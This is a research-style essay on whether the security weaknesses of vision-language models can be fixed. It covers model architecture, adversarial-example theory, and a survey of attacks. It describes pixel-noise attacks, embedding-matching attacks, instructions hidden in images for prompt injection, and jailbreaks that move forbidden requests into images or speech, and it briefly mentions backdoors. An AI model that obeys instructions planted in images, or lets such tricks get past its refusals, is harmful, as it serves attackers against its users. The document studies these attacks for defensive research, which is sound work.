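# Can the security vulnerabilities of multimodal AI models be fixed?

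## Multimodal models, the attacks on them, and what a fix would mean

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images and sound. The most common type is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. A user can upload a photograph and ask what it contains, or let the model look at a screenshot and decide which button to press. The image often comes from a source other than the user, such as a website, an email or a poster placed in front of a camera, which gives strangers a way to influence the model. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) compares the added inputs to extra doors in a house.

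Researchers disagree about whether the security vulnerabilities of multimodal models can be fixed. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "fixed" and "intractable" to mean different things.

### How an image reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and predicts the next token from all the vectors so far. A photograph isn't made of words, so it has to be turned into vectors differently. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. A network called an encoder cuts the picture into small squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and makes a vector from each. It then runs these vectors through a transformer, the type of network that language models also use, so that each one reflects the rest of the picture as well as its own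 square. Vo calls the results visual tokens.

LLaVA, the open model of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), shows the whole chain in its simplest form. Its encoder comes from CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, and its language model, Vicuna, comes from another project. A projector converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the LLaVA-1.5 encoder divides images 336 pixels wide into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder outputs 1,024 numbers for each patch, and the projector expands these to 5,120, the width of the language model's own word vectors. The model then processes the 576 image tokens and the tokens of the user's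 question as one sequence.

Two features of this design matter for security. First, an image token can be almost any point in the space, while a text token must come from the vocabulary. An attacker can therefore use gradients to guide tiny changes to an image's pixels, but has to search through discrete substitutions in text. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that gradient-based attacks on text were much slower and less reliable than those on images. Second, the input has no reliable privilege levels, as the same paper points out. Any token can in principle influence the whole output, whether it came from the developer, the user or a stranger's picture.

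LLaVA is an adapter design, which joins a finished encoder to a finished language model. The alternative is to train one model on several kinds of input from the start. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, sort models into three groups by how deeply the inputs mix:

- Late fusion is the LLaVA pattern of encoder, projector and language model.
- Mid-fusion keeps separate encoders but feeds their output into a backbone built for joint processing. Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 are examples.
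- Early fusion does away with independent encoders and maps every input into one space for a single transformer, as Chameleon does.

An and colleagues still call the separate vision encoder the dominant choice for models that interpret images. Their comparison table covers only models with a published architecture, so it doesn't show which design closed commercial models use.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies LLaVA as "early fusion", the opposite of An and colleagues' label. When comparing papers, it is safer to check whether a model has a separately trained encoder in front of the language model.

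*Foundational Challenges* lists as an open question whether the choice between early and late fusion affects security, and the older evidence is thin. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) tested small action-recognition networks on two to five video frames, with one frame under attack. A network that joined the frames at the start was significantly less robust than one that handled each frame alone and averaged the answers. The paper's explanation is that early mixing lets the attacked input contaminate the features of the clean ones. But LLaVA mixes image and text tokens throughout the language model instead of averaging separate answers, so "late fusion" in the 2022 sense describes a more isolated design than anything in the LLaVA family. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) did compare the two modern designs and found that early fusion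 consistently did better, but it measured ordinary performance, not resistance to attack.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures and words

Many models use CLIP's encoder or a relative of it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe CLIP's training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its caption.

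Two encoders learn this together, one for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector per item. For a batch of N pairs there are N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Training pushes up the cosine similarity of the real pairs (it makes their vectors point in nearly the same direction) and pushes down the similarity of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which means just over a billion pairings at each step. The outcome is a shared embedding space, a vector space in which an image of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together, at least relative to other captions. (Image vectors and text vectors still keep to separate regions of the space, a separation that researchers call the modality gap.)

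The training objective rewards correct matching on ordinary images from the web but has no term that would keep an image's vector in place when somebody deliberately alters the pixels. CLIP also learned to read text in images, presumably because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition among the skills it acquired. Written words in an image therefore affect where its vector lands, which helps with reading street signs but also helps attackers.

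LLaVA uses CLIP's 576 patch vectors rather than the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. An attack that moves an image to a chosen place in CLIP's shared space therefore does not necessarily move LLaVA's image tokens correspondingly, and researchers have to test this for each model.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

The phrase "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". They differ from blur or camera noise because they are worst-case. A network can cope well with random noise of a given size and still fail on one particular pattern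 of the same size.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here x is the original image, δ the change to it, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The condition under the "max" means that the attacker may not change any pixel value by more than ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget.

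A common budget is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. Most people would not notice the change in a photograph of leaves or a crowd, but it may show as faint coloured grain in a clear sky. The attacker still has a lot of freedom within this limit, because an image of 336 by 336 pixels has about 339,000 such values and the attacker can choose the shift for every one of them.

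A vision-language model can produce any text, so its attackers have more possible goals than attackers of a classifier, which has one right label for each input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines three kinds of attack. An untargeted attack maximises the distance from the correct output, as above. A targeted attack minimises the loss for a text the attacker has chosen. A jailbreak maximises the probability of harmful output that the model was trained to refuse to produce. Each input type has its own limit on how much the attacker may change it, so an attack can slightly alter the image and the sound at once.

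How well an attacker can solve any of these problems depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show for every pixel whether a small increase raises or lowers the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. They are especially relevant to multimodal models because a company may attach a publicly available encoder to a secret language model, which gives the attacker full access to the part that processes the image but none to the rest.

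An attacker without access can also build the adversarial image on a different model and try it on the target. Researchers call this transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already found that examples made for one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. It is harder to say whether images made for one vision-language model also fool others, and how far white-box results apply to closed commercial systems depends on the answer.

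Jain and colleagues tabulated experiments from 65 works and found that 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. Of the 65, 58 involved images or video and only 9 involved audio, so research on multimodal security is mostly about images for now.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The attacks in this literature exploit at least four different weaknesses, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

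An attacker can add **optimised noise** to an image by adjusting its pixels until the model gives a chosen output. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open Google model that joins the SigLIP image encoder to the Gemma 2 language model. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the fixed question was whether to stop or go. The attack used white-box access to compare the model's scores for the two words and change the pixels to favour "go". "Stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8 after four steps, but "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1 after eight. The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", which a developer expecting only "stop" or "go" might not have considered.

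**A second kind of attack tunes an image to match another input's embedding.** The attacker again optimises pixels, but targets the vector that the encoder produces rather than the final text. Jain and colleagues describe "adversarial illusions", ordinary-looking images whose embeddings are close to those of unrelated texts. In a related attack, researchers placed an image's embedding close to that of harmful content and paired the image with a generic written prompt. They needed access to the encoder but not to the language model. The second kind overlaps with the first, since both can use the same faint noise. The distinction still matters because the second kind depends on how the shared embedding space is laid out and on which encoder a product uses.

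**Legible words or instructions inside an image.** An attacker can use these without any optimisation. *Foundational Challenges* notes that people got past the safeguards of GPT-4Vision, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input, by writing the jailbreak text in the picture. An attacker can hide the words from human readers by printing them in a colour barely different from the background. If a model summarising a web page follows an instruction in one of the page's images, that is prompt injection, in which a model treats material it is processing as if it came from its user. Here the encoder reads the words correctly, and the failure lies in what the model does with them.

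**Some attacks move a harmful request out of text.** A model that refuses a typed request may answer the same request when it arrives as a picture or a recording. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites FigStep, which rewords a forbidden request and presents it as an image of text. Jain and colleagues cite tests in which harmful questions succeeded at high rates when spoken. The image version can look just like the third kind, because both put words in a picture, but here the user is the attacker and the model's refusal training has failed to carry over from typed text to other inputs.

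A perturbation budget has a clear meaning for the first two kinds but almost none for the last two, because an attacker who uses a printed sentence doesn't need to keep its pixel values within 8/255 of a blank page's.

Jain and colleagues divide the field differently, by what the attacker wants. Their taxonomy has four families. Integrity attacks make the output wrong. Safety and jailbreak attacks make it forbidden. Control and injection attacks make the model follow somebody else's instructions or misuse its tools. Poisoning and backdoor attacks corrupt the training data or a component, so that the model misbehaves later when a trigger appears. The two divisions cut across each other:

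| Weakness exploited | Where it appears in the taxonomy of Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Optimised noise | Integrity (false image descriptions), safety (one image that unlocks many refusals), control (unwanted tool calls) |
| Matched embedding | Integrity (false association between image and text), safety (images or sounds aligned with a harmful instruction) |
| Legible words | Integrity (misleading labels), control (prompt injection) |
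| Request moved out of text | Safety |

Sorting attacks by goal suits a company that wants to know what could go wrong. It is less helpful for judging remedies, because a jailbreak by faint noise and a jailbreak by printed words have little in common besides their goal. Jain and colleagues seem to have met this difficulty too, since a second part of their survey maps attacks to underlying causes, such as weaknesses of the embedding space or of visual processing. Those groups are much closer to the four weaknesses above. The table has no row for poisoning because it requires influence over the model's training, and its remedies (cleaning data, checking components) are also separate.

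Other surveys classify the attacks differently. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them by input type. Li and colleagues sort them by where in the model the failure arises: in one input, in the alignment between inputs, or in their combination. They discuss some of the same attacks under two headings, which suggests that no scheme can divide the attacks without overlap.

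### What "fixed" and "intractable" can mean

In the strongest sense, a vulnerability is fixed when no image that looks harmless to a person can make the model misbehave. No test can establish this, because tests only try attacks that somebody thought of. Even a very thorough search can miss attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that it always ended at similar loss values. They took this to suggest that gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

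A narrower kind of fix is certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the output. Such proofs exist for image classifiers, and researchers have begun to extend them to the encoders of vision-language models. Jain and colleagues judge that certifying the whole chain, through fusion and text generation to instruction-following, remains difficult. A certificate also does not cover anything outside its stated limit, which includes every attack that uses legible words.

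More modestly, one could call the problem fixed when attacks through images and sound work no better than attacks through text. A model that met this standard would still be vulnerable, because text attacks work, but accepting images and sound would not make it more vulnerable.

In the last sense of a fix, the model can still be fooled, but the software around it keeps the mistake from doing damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) states that a malicious instruction in an image should not gain authority just because software converted it into text. One proposal in *Foundational Challenges* uses two language models. The first takes the user's instructions and plans the work but never reads outside material. The second reads that material but cannot give orders. NVIDIA likewise advises developers to check inputs and outputs and to add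 safety controls, because the security of the product depends on more than the model. *Foundational Challenges* also reports the objection that a sufficiently resourceful attacker should in principle get past the complexity that layered safeguards add, and that attackers who fail do so only for practical reasons.

"Intractable" is just as loose. It can mean mathematically unavoidable, so that any network of a certain type must have adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a claim of this type for one family of image networks. It can also mean that a remedy exists but requires too much data or computing power. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, which is a problem of resources rather than a mathematical limit. Finally, it can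 mean that removing the vulnerability would also remove a capability people want. A model that could not read text in images would be immune to printed instructions, but it would be useless for reading receipts and screenshots.

Because these senses differ, views that seem opposed can be compatible. For example, someone can believe that adversarial examples are mathematically unavoidable and also that a well-built product can be safe to use.

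Researchers take two broad positions on whether these vulnerabilities can be fixed. The hopeful one is that the vulnerabilities come from how people have trained and assembled the models so far. Mądry and colleagues expressed it in 2017, concluding that "secure neural networks are within reach". They were writing about image classifiers, and they proposed specifying exactly what the attacker may do and then training the network on attacked images (adversarial training). For multimodal models, this view implies more robust encoders, refusal training that covers images and speech as well as text, and perhaps a different architecture.

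On the pessimistic view, some routes of attack will always stay open. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) argues that adversarial examples are fundamentally difficult to address and had remained unsolved after a decade of study, and that each added input type widens the attack surface. It asks how anyone can align an AI system in a hostile environment without solving them first. *Foundational Challenges* says more cautiously that computer vision researchers have worked on the problem for a long time without solving it, and that there is no obvious reason to expect a better outcome for multimodal models.

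## Theorems about whether adversarial examples can be avoided

If adversarial examples were mathematically unavoidable, better training could not remove them. Several theorems establish something close to unavoidability under stated assumptions, but researchers dispute whether real images meet those assumptions. The theorems concern small changes, so they apply to optimised noise and matched embeddings but hardly to instructions printed in a picture.

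### Concentration of measure

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 brightness values, so mathematicians can treat it as a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. In such a space, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A band reaching 0.42 degrees either side of the equator (about 47 kilometres on the Earth) covers roughly 0.7% of the surface of a globe, but more than 98% of the surface of a sphere in 150,528 dimensions. If the sphere has radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with this many coordinates each one is typically only about 0.0026 in size. A point's height above the equator is one of those coordinates, which is why nearly every point is close to the equator, and the same is true for any other choice of equator.

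This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region of any shape fills at least half of the space, almost every point outside it is a short distance away. On a sphere, this follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which shows that of all regions covering half the sphere, a half sphere grows least when extended by a given distance. A more contorted region of the same size grows at least as much.

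Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Their data points lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the classifier gives every point on the sphere a label. Take a class c whose label covers at most half of the sphere (with two or more classes there is always one). The other labels together cover at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within a short distance ε of one of them. A member of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no other label lies within ε. All the safe points must therefore fit into the small area that is left over. A randomly drawn member of class c is unsafe with probability at least

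$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions and ε is a distance along the sphere's surface. V_c is a cap on how densely the class is packed: its highest density anywhere, divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the sphere. The cap is there because the geometry only limits the area of the safe region, and a class could have most of its members inside that area.

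The proof assumes only a space divided into labelled regions and does not depend on neural networks or training. It therefore also covers a vision-language model, provided we fix the question and sort the model's answers into acceptable and unacceptable.

### The bound for a 224 by 224 image

Suppose first that the class is spread evenly, so that V_c = 1. Setting the probability to 99% and solving for ε gives 0.0074 radians, or 0.42 degrees, on a sphere where two random points are typically 90 degrees apart. In a mid-grey picture, with all values near 128, a change of that relative size moves each value by about one brightness step on average, well within the common budget of 8/255. (The conversion is rough, since real images don't lie on a sphere.)

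The result depends heavily on the density cap:

| Density cap V_c | Distance ε at which 99% of the class is unsafe | Average change to a mid-grey image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1 step |
| 10^100 | 0.056 | 7 steps |
| 10^1,000 | 0.18 | 22 steps |
| 10^10,000 | 0.55 | 70 steps |

A density cap of 10^100 is low for a space with 150,528 dimensions. A class that used only half of the available range in each dimension would occupy 1/2^150,528 of the space, so its density would be about 10^45,000.

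Pixel values run from a minimum to a maximum, so images lie in a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a second bound for that case. With each value scaled to run from 0 to 1, a member of class c is unsafe with probability at least 1 − U_c·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U_c is again the density cap and ε is now straight-line distance. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent, an error that a later paper corrected.) For an evenly spread class, ε = 1 makes more than 99% of images unsafe, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 388. A change of that size averages less than one brightness step per value.

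The cube bound assumes the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels, whereas most attack experiments limit the change to each pixel separately. Under a per-pixel limit such as 8/255, the bound gives almost no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues found that a cleverer proof wouldn't strengthen the bound much, because one can construct regions in the cube that come close to it.

An attacker who wants a jailbreak or a particular sentence needs a specific output rather than any wrong label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) extends the cube argument to chosen labels. If the target label covers a fraction V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). Because of the logarithm, even a target region that fills one part in 10^100 of the cube adds only about 8.6.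 A change of length 10, or six to seven brightness steps per value on average, would reach that region from more than 99% of the cube. For evenly spread images, even a very rare harmful output would therefore be close to almost every picture. In the paper's tests on trained classifiers at 400 by 400 pixels, forcing a chosen label took on average about 2 to 4 times as much squared distortion as forcing any wrong label.

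### Real images are not evenly spread

If an image class were spread evenly over the space of possible pixel arrays, it would consist almost entirely of coloured static. Photographs of dogs occupy a tiny part of that space, since neighbouring pixels tend to match and the picture has to contain a dog. Pal, Sulam and Vidal based their reply, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), on this fact. They call a class "concentrated" if most of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This property is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed it "localized", the term used in the rest of this section.

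Pal and colleagues proved a result in each direction. If a classifier exists that gets at most a fraction δ of cases wrong when an attacker may move each input by up to ε, then at least one class must be localized, meaning that all but δ of its probability lies in a volume of at most C·exp(−dε), where d is the number of input dimensions and C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. They reason that the robustly classified points lie at least ε inside the class's region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region leaves almost no volume.

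Localization alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. The result in the other direction therefore also requires the classes to be separated. A robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own small set and rarely falls within 2ε of another class's set. This classifier gives each set's label to every point within ε of that set and resolves the few overlaps.

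One of their examples shows how this avoids the sphere bound. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a chosen point, and its density grows without limit towards that point. The other class is spread over the rest of the sphere. V_c is therefore infinite, and the bound rules nothing out. A single flat cut through the sphere separates the two classes robustly. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the concentrated class, and almost none of the other, across the cut.

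Shafahi and colleagues had already listed very dense classes among the ways to escape their bounds. Another was to allow the classifier to answer "don't know", though an attacker could then alter images to get that answer. A third was that adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. They still suspected that the limits for complex images were far worse than intuition suggests.

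Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure how localized real image classes are, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they fitted the smallest box they could around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed its volume. For the seed photographs, the typical side of the box was about 45% of the full brightness range at 32 by 32 pixels and about 5% at 96 by 96. With densities like these, the cube bound guarantees nothing until the average change reaches about half of the brightness range at the lower resolution and nearly all of it at the higher, whereas real attacks need changes of a few brightness steps at most.

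These volumes are probably too small. The seed dataset has only 300 original images per class, so the researchers had to generate about 100 altered copies of each to get 30,000 images per class, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at the highest resolution. A box around so few, such similar points will look thin in many directions, which may explain some of the apparent shrinkage at higher resolution. But the bound fails by such a wide margin that a better estimate probably wouldn't make it hold. I would treat the claim that the inevitability theorem applies to natural photographs as refuted for practical purposes.

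### A robust classifier may exist without training finding it

The theorem of Pal and colleagues assumes that one already knows the small sets on which the classes lie. It provides no general method for finding these sets from examples, and they note that it is compatible with results on how hard robust classifiers are to compute. They built a robust classifier for one special case, data near a few flat subspaces, and tested it mainly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They acknowledge that real datasets may not have that structure. It is also unknown whether natural image classes are separated well enough, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check.

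Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, describes a result by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić that any training procedure for a network of fixed architecture must allow for cases of either inaccuracy or instability. According to their paper's title, this happens "despite the existence of stable neural networks", so a stable network can exist without training being guaranteed to find it. Higham advises looking for ways to break the assumptions behind theorems that adversarial examples are inevitable, for instance by reducing the number of dimensions the network actually uses.

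The 2026 paper's experiments suggest that ordinary training does leave networks much less robust than they could be, or at least that a network isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, and trained 192 networks on them. The networks covered four architectures, including a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top, each without a defence and with three different defences. The researchers then searched for the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

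Higher resolution made the attacks easier on all three datasets. Fooling the most robust network at each resolution took a smaller mean squared change at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64, about 6 times smaller on food pictures and over 20 times smaller on AI-generated pictures. On food, this corresponds to a fall from about 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9.

The measured factors lie between the predictions of the two theories. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so if the attacker needed the same total distance at every resolution, as in the cube bound for evenly spread data, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels leaves the fundamental limit per pixel unchanged, so the factor would be 1. An intermediate factor makes sense for real photographs, where extra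 pixels bring some new detail and a lot of repetition.

But the measurements can't separate a limit in the data from a weakness of training. In the experiment with enlarged digits, ordinarily trained networks became far easier to fool, even though the theorem showed that enlarging the digits changed nothing fundamental. Adversarial training brought the results into line with the theorem. Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, at almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 against 3,072). They found the photographs much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, and attributed this to their greater complexity. The 2026 paper leaves open whether geometry, data or network design causes its trend.

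### Robustness can cost accuracy

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may be less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One feature equals the label with probability r, say 95%, and has the wrong sign otherwise. Each of the remaining k features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is about 3/√k. With 10,000 such features, η is 0.03, so any one of them predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but their average predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time.

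An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average then points to the wrong label just as reliably as it pointed to the right one. The strong feature survives, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. The theorem states that for any classifier with an error rate of α on ordinary inputs,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-r}\,\alpha$$

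With r = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases. More data doesn't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of the task itself.

The bound depends on the assumption that the task has no feature that is both perfectly reliable and hard to alter. If r were 0.999, the fraction would be 999 and the bound would no longer restrict a 99% accurate classifier. How closely photographs resemble this task has to be tested by experiment. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on full image datasets lowered accuracy, although it sometimes raised accuracy when there were very few training examples. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and also found that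 the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. On one of its fitted curves, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the change an attacker needs. The comparison shows correlations among the models of the time, and a later section covers the drawbacks of robust training in multimodal models.

The theorem describes a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, so it leaves open the possibility of a fix. In the example, the model gives up four percentage points of accuracy. A company might gladly accept that loss for a model that controls a browser, but less readily for one that reads medical scans. The same paper shows that ordinary training won't make this trade by itself. For one standard type of linear classifier on this task, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% under attack, whereas adversarial training finds the 95% solution.

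### Smooth fitting needs many more parameters

Another possible cost is size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. A model with a small Lipschitz constant can't jump to a different answer after a tiny change. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions, they proved that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

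$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the label noise, the part of the labels that can't be predicted from the inputs, and τ is how far the model's mean squared training error falls below σ². With about as many parameters as examples (p ≈ n), the Lipschitz constant must grow like √d, which is 388 for a 224 by 224 image. To keep it from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

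The proof uses concentration of measure again. A smooth function on high-dimensional data gives almost the same output nearly everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For one function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching all n labels is at most around exp(−nd/L²). Choosing among more functions raises this chance, but p parameters give only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so a fit becomes plausible only once p reaches nd/L².

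The law rests on three assumptions:

- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any smooth function of them stays close to its average. A mixture of several such groups is also allowed, so the classes can form separate clusters.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should permit.

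The law covers only models that fit their training data below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that one could therefore avoid it by stopping training once the model reaches that level. The law might not apply to a multimodal model that never memorises the noise in its captions.

Bubeck and Sellke also applied their law to real datasets, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". On MNIST, experiments by Mądry and colleagues had shown robust accuracy jumping from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and still improving at 3 million. The law predicts a threshold of 1 to 10 million, assuming digits vary in 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet's 14 million images, the same reasoning gives at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist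 yet because the networks were too small. The same estimate for CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would be between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters, but CLIP's matching task isn't the kind of fitting the law describes, so I would rely only on the figure's order of magnitude.

Later work has generalized the law without making robustness look easier to achieve. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) reports that a July 2026 preprint by Shmalo proved the original conjecture for two-layer networks up to a logarithmic factor. It also extends the law to less tightly concentrated inputs, to several outputs and to examples that depend on one another. However, the factor d depends on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped that assumption, and Peter quotes its bound for general bounded data as being of order √(n/p). Without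 the d, the bound no longer requires more parameters than examples.

Having enough parameters is also necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke's matching construction, which needs about n(d+1) parameters, stores every training example and puts a smooth bump around it, which is not a practical way to recognise photographs. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model, random features, remains non-robust however many parameters it has. A fix may therefore require scale, but the law gives no reason to expect larger models to become robust on their own.

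### What follows from adding an input

None of these results was written for models that take images and text together. A much simpler argument covers that case, and it needs only the definition of worst-case loss. Let θ be the weights of a fixed model, x an image, T the set of texts the attacker may use and Δ the set of changes the attacker may make to the image, including no change at all. With the correct output held fixed,

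$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta,\;t\in T} L(\theta, x+\delta, t)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_{t\in T} L(\theta, x, t)$$

An attacker who controls both the image and the text can always leave the image unchanged and use the best text attack, so controlling both is at least as effective as controlling the text alone. The same holds after averaging over many images and questions, as Tsipras and colleagues do in their definition of adversarial loss. To this extent, the claim that every added input widens the attack surface is correct.

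The inequality does not show how much worse the worst case gets when an attacker can change the image as well as the text. The two sides are equal if the model ignores the image, and nearly equal if small changes to the image barely affect the output. The inequality also compares two attackers facing the same model, whereas developers need to know whether they could train a different model, with weights θ′, whose worst case over images and text is acceptable. The new model's worst case over both inputs could well be lower than the present model's worst case over text alone.

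Part of this ordering holds even if the developer retrains the model. Across all the models a developer could train, the lowest achievable worst case against both kinds of attack can't be lower than the one against text attacks only, because the inequality holds for each model. But this only ranks the two values, so both could be low enough for safe use, or text attacks alone could already make both unacceptable.

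A second input can also make a model safer if the attacker can't alter it. For example, if an attacker controls only the text and types that a red traffic light is green, a photograph of the light can show that the claim is false. A model that sees the photograph may then be safer than one that has only the text.

### Does human vision show that robustness is possible?

People recognise objects in photographs and hardly notice the noise that fools a network. Pal and colleagues therefore treat humans as a good, if imperfect, robust classifier, which by their theorem means that natural images should be localized. This argument is reasonable, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore fragile cues that machines use. Human vision may trade some accuracy for robustness, in which case it doesn't show that a classifier can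 have both in full.

People may also be less robust than they seem. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so the researchers optimised each image to fool ten networks at once and hoped it would also fool people. They put a layer in front of each network to imitate how the eye blurs what is away from the centre of gaze. The change to each image was 32 brightness steps, four times the common budget. It was visible on the screen, but a person with unlimited time would still have named the same object.

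Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and the viewer chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Such a short exposure limits the brain's feedback processing, which the networks lack. To check that the noise wasn't just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also showed images with the same noise pattern flipped upside down. Another condition tested whether the noise could steer a forced guess when neither answer was right. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog.

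Elsayed and colleagues found that the adversarial images influenced what people chose. Some patterns that mislead networks evidently carry information that human vision also uses, at least in its first fraction of a second. This weakens the idea that human perception is immune to adversarial examples. However, the changes to the images were large and people saw them very briefly, so the result doesn't show that faint noise can mislead people who have time to look.

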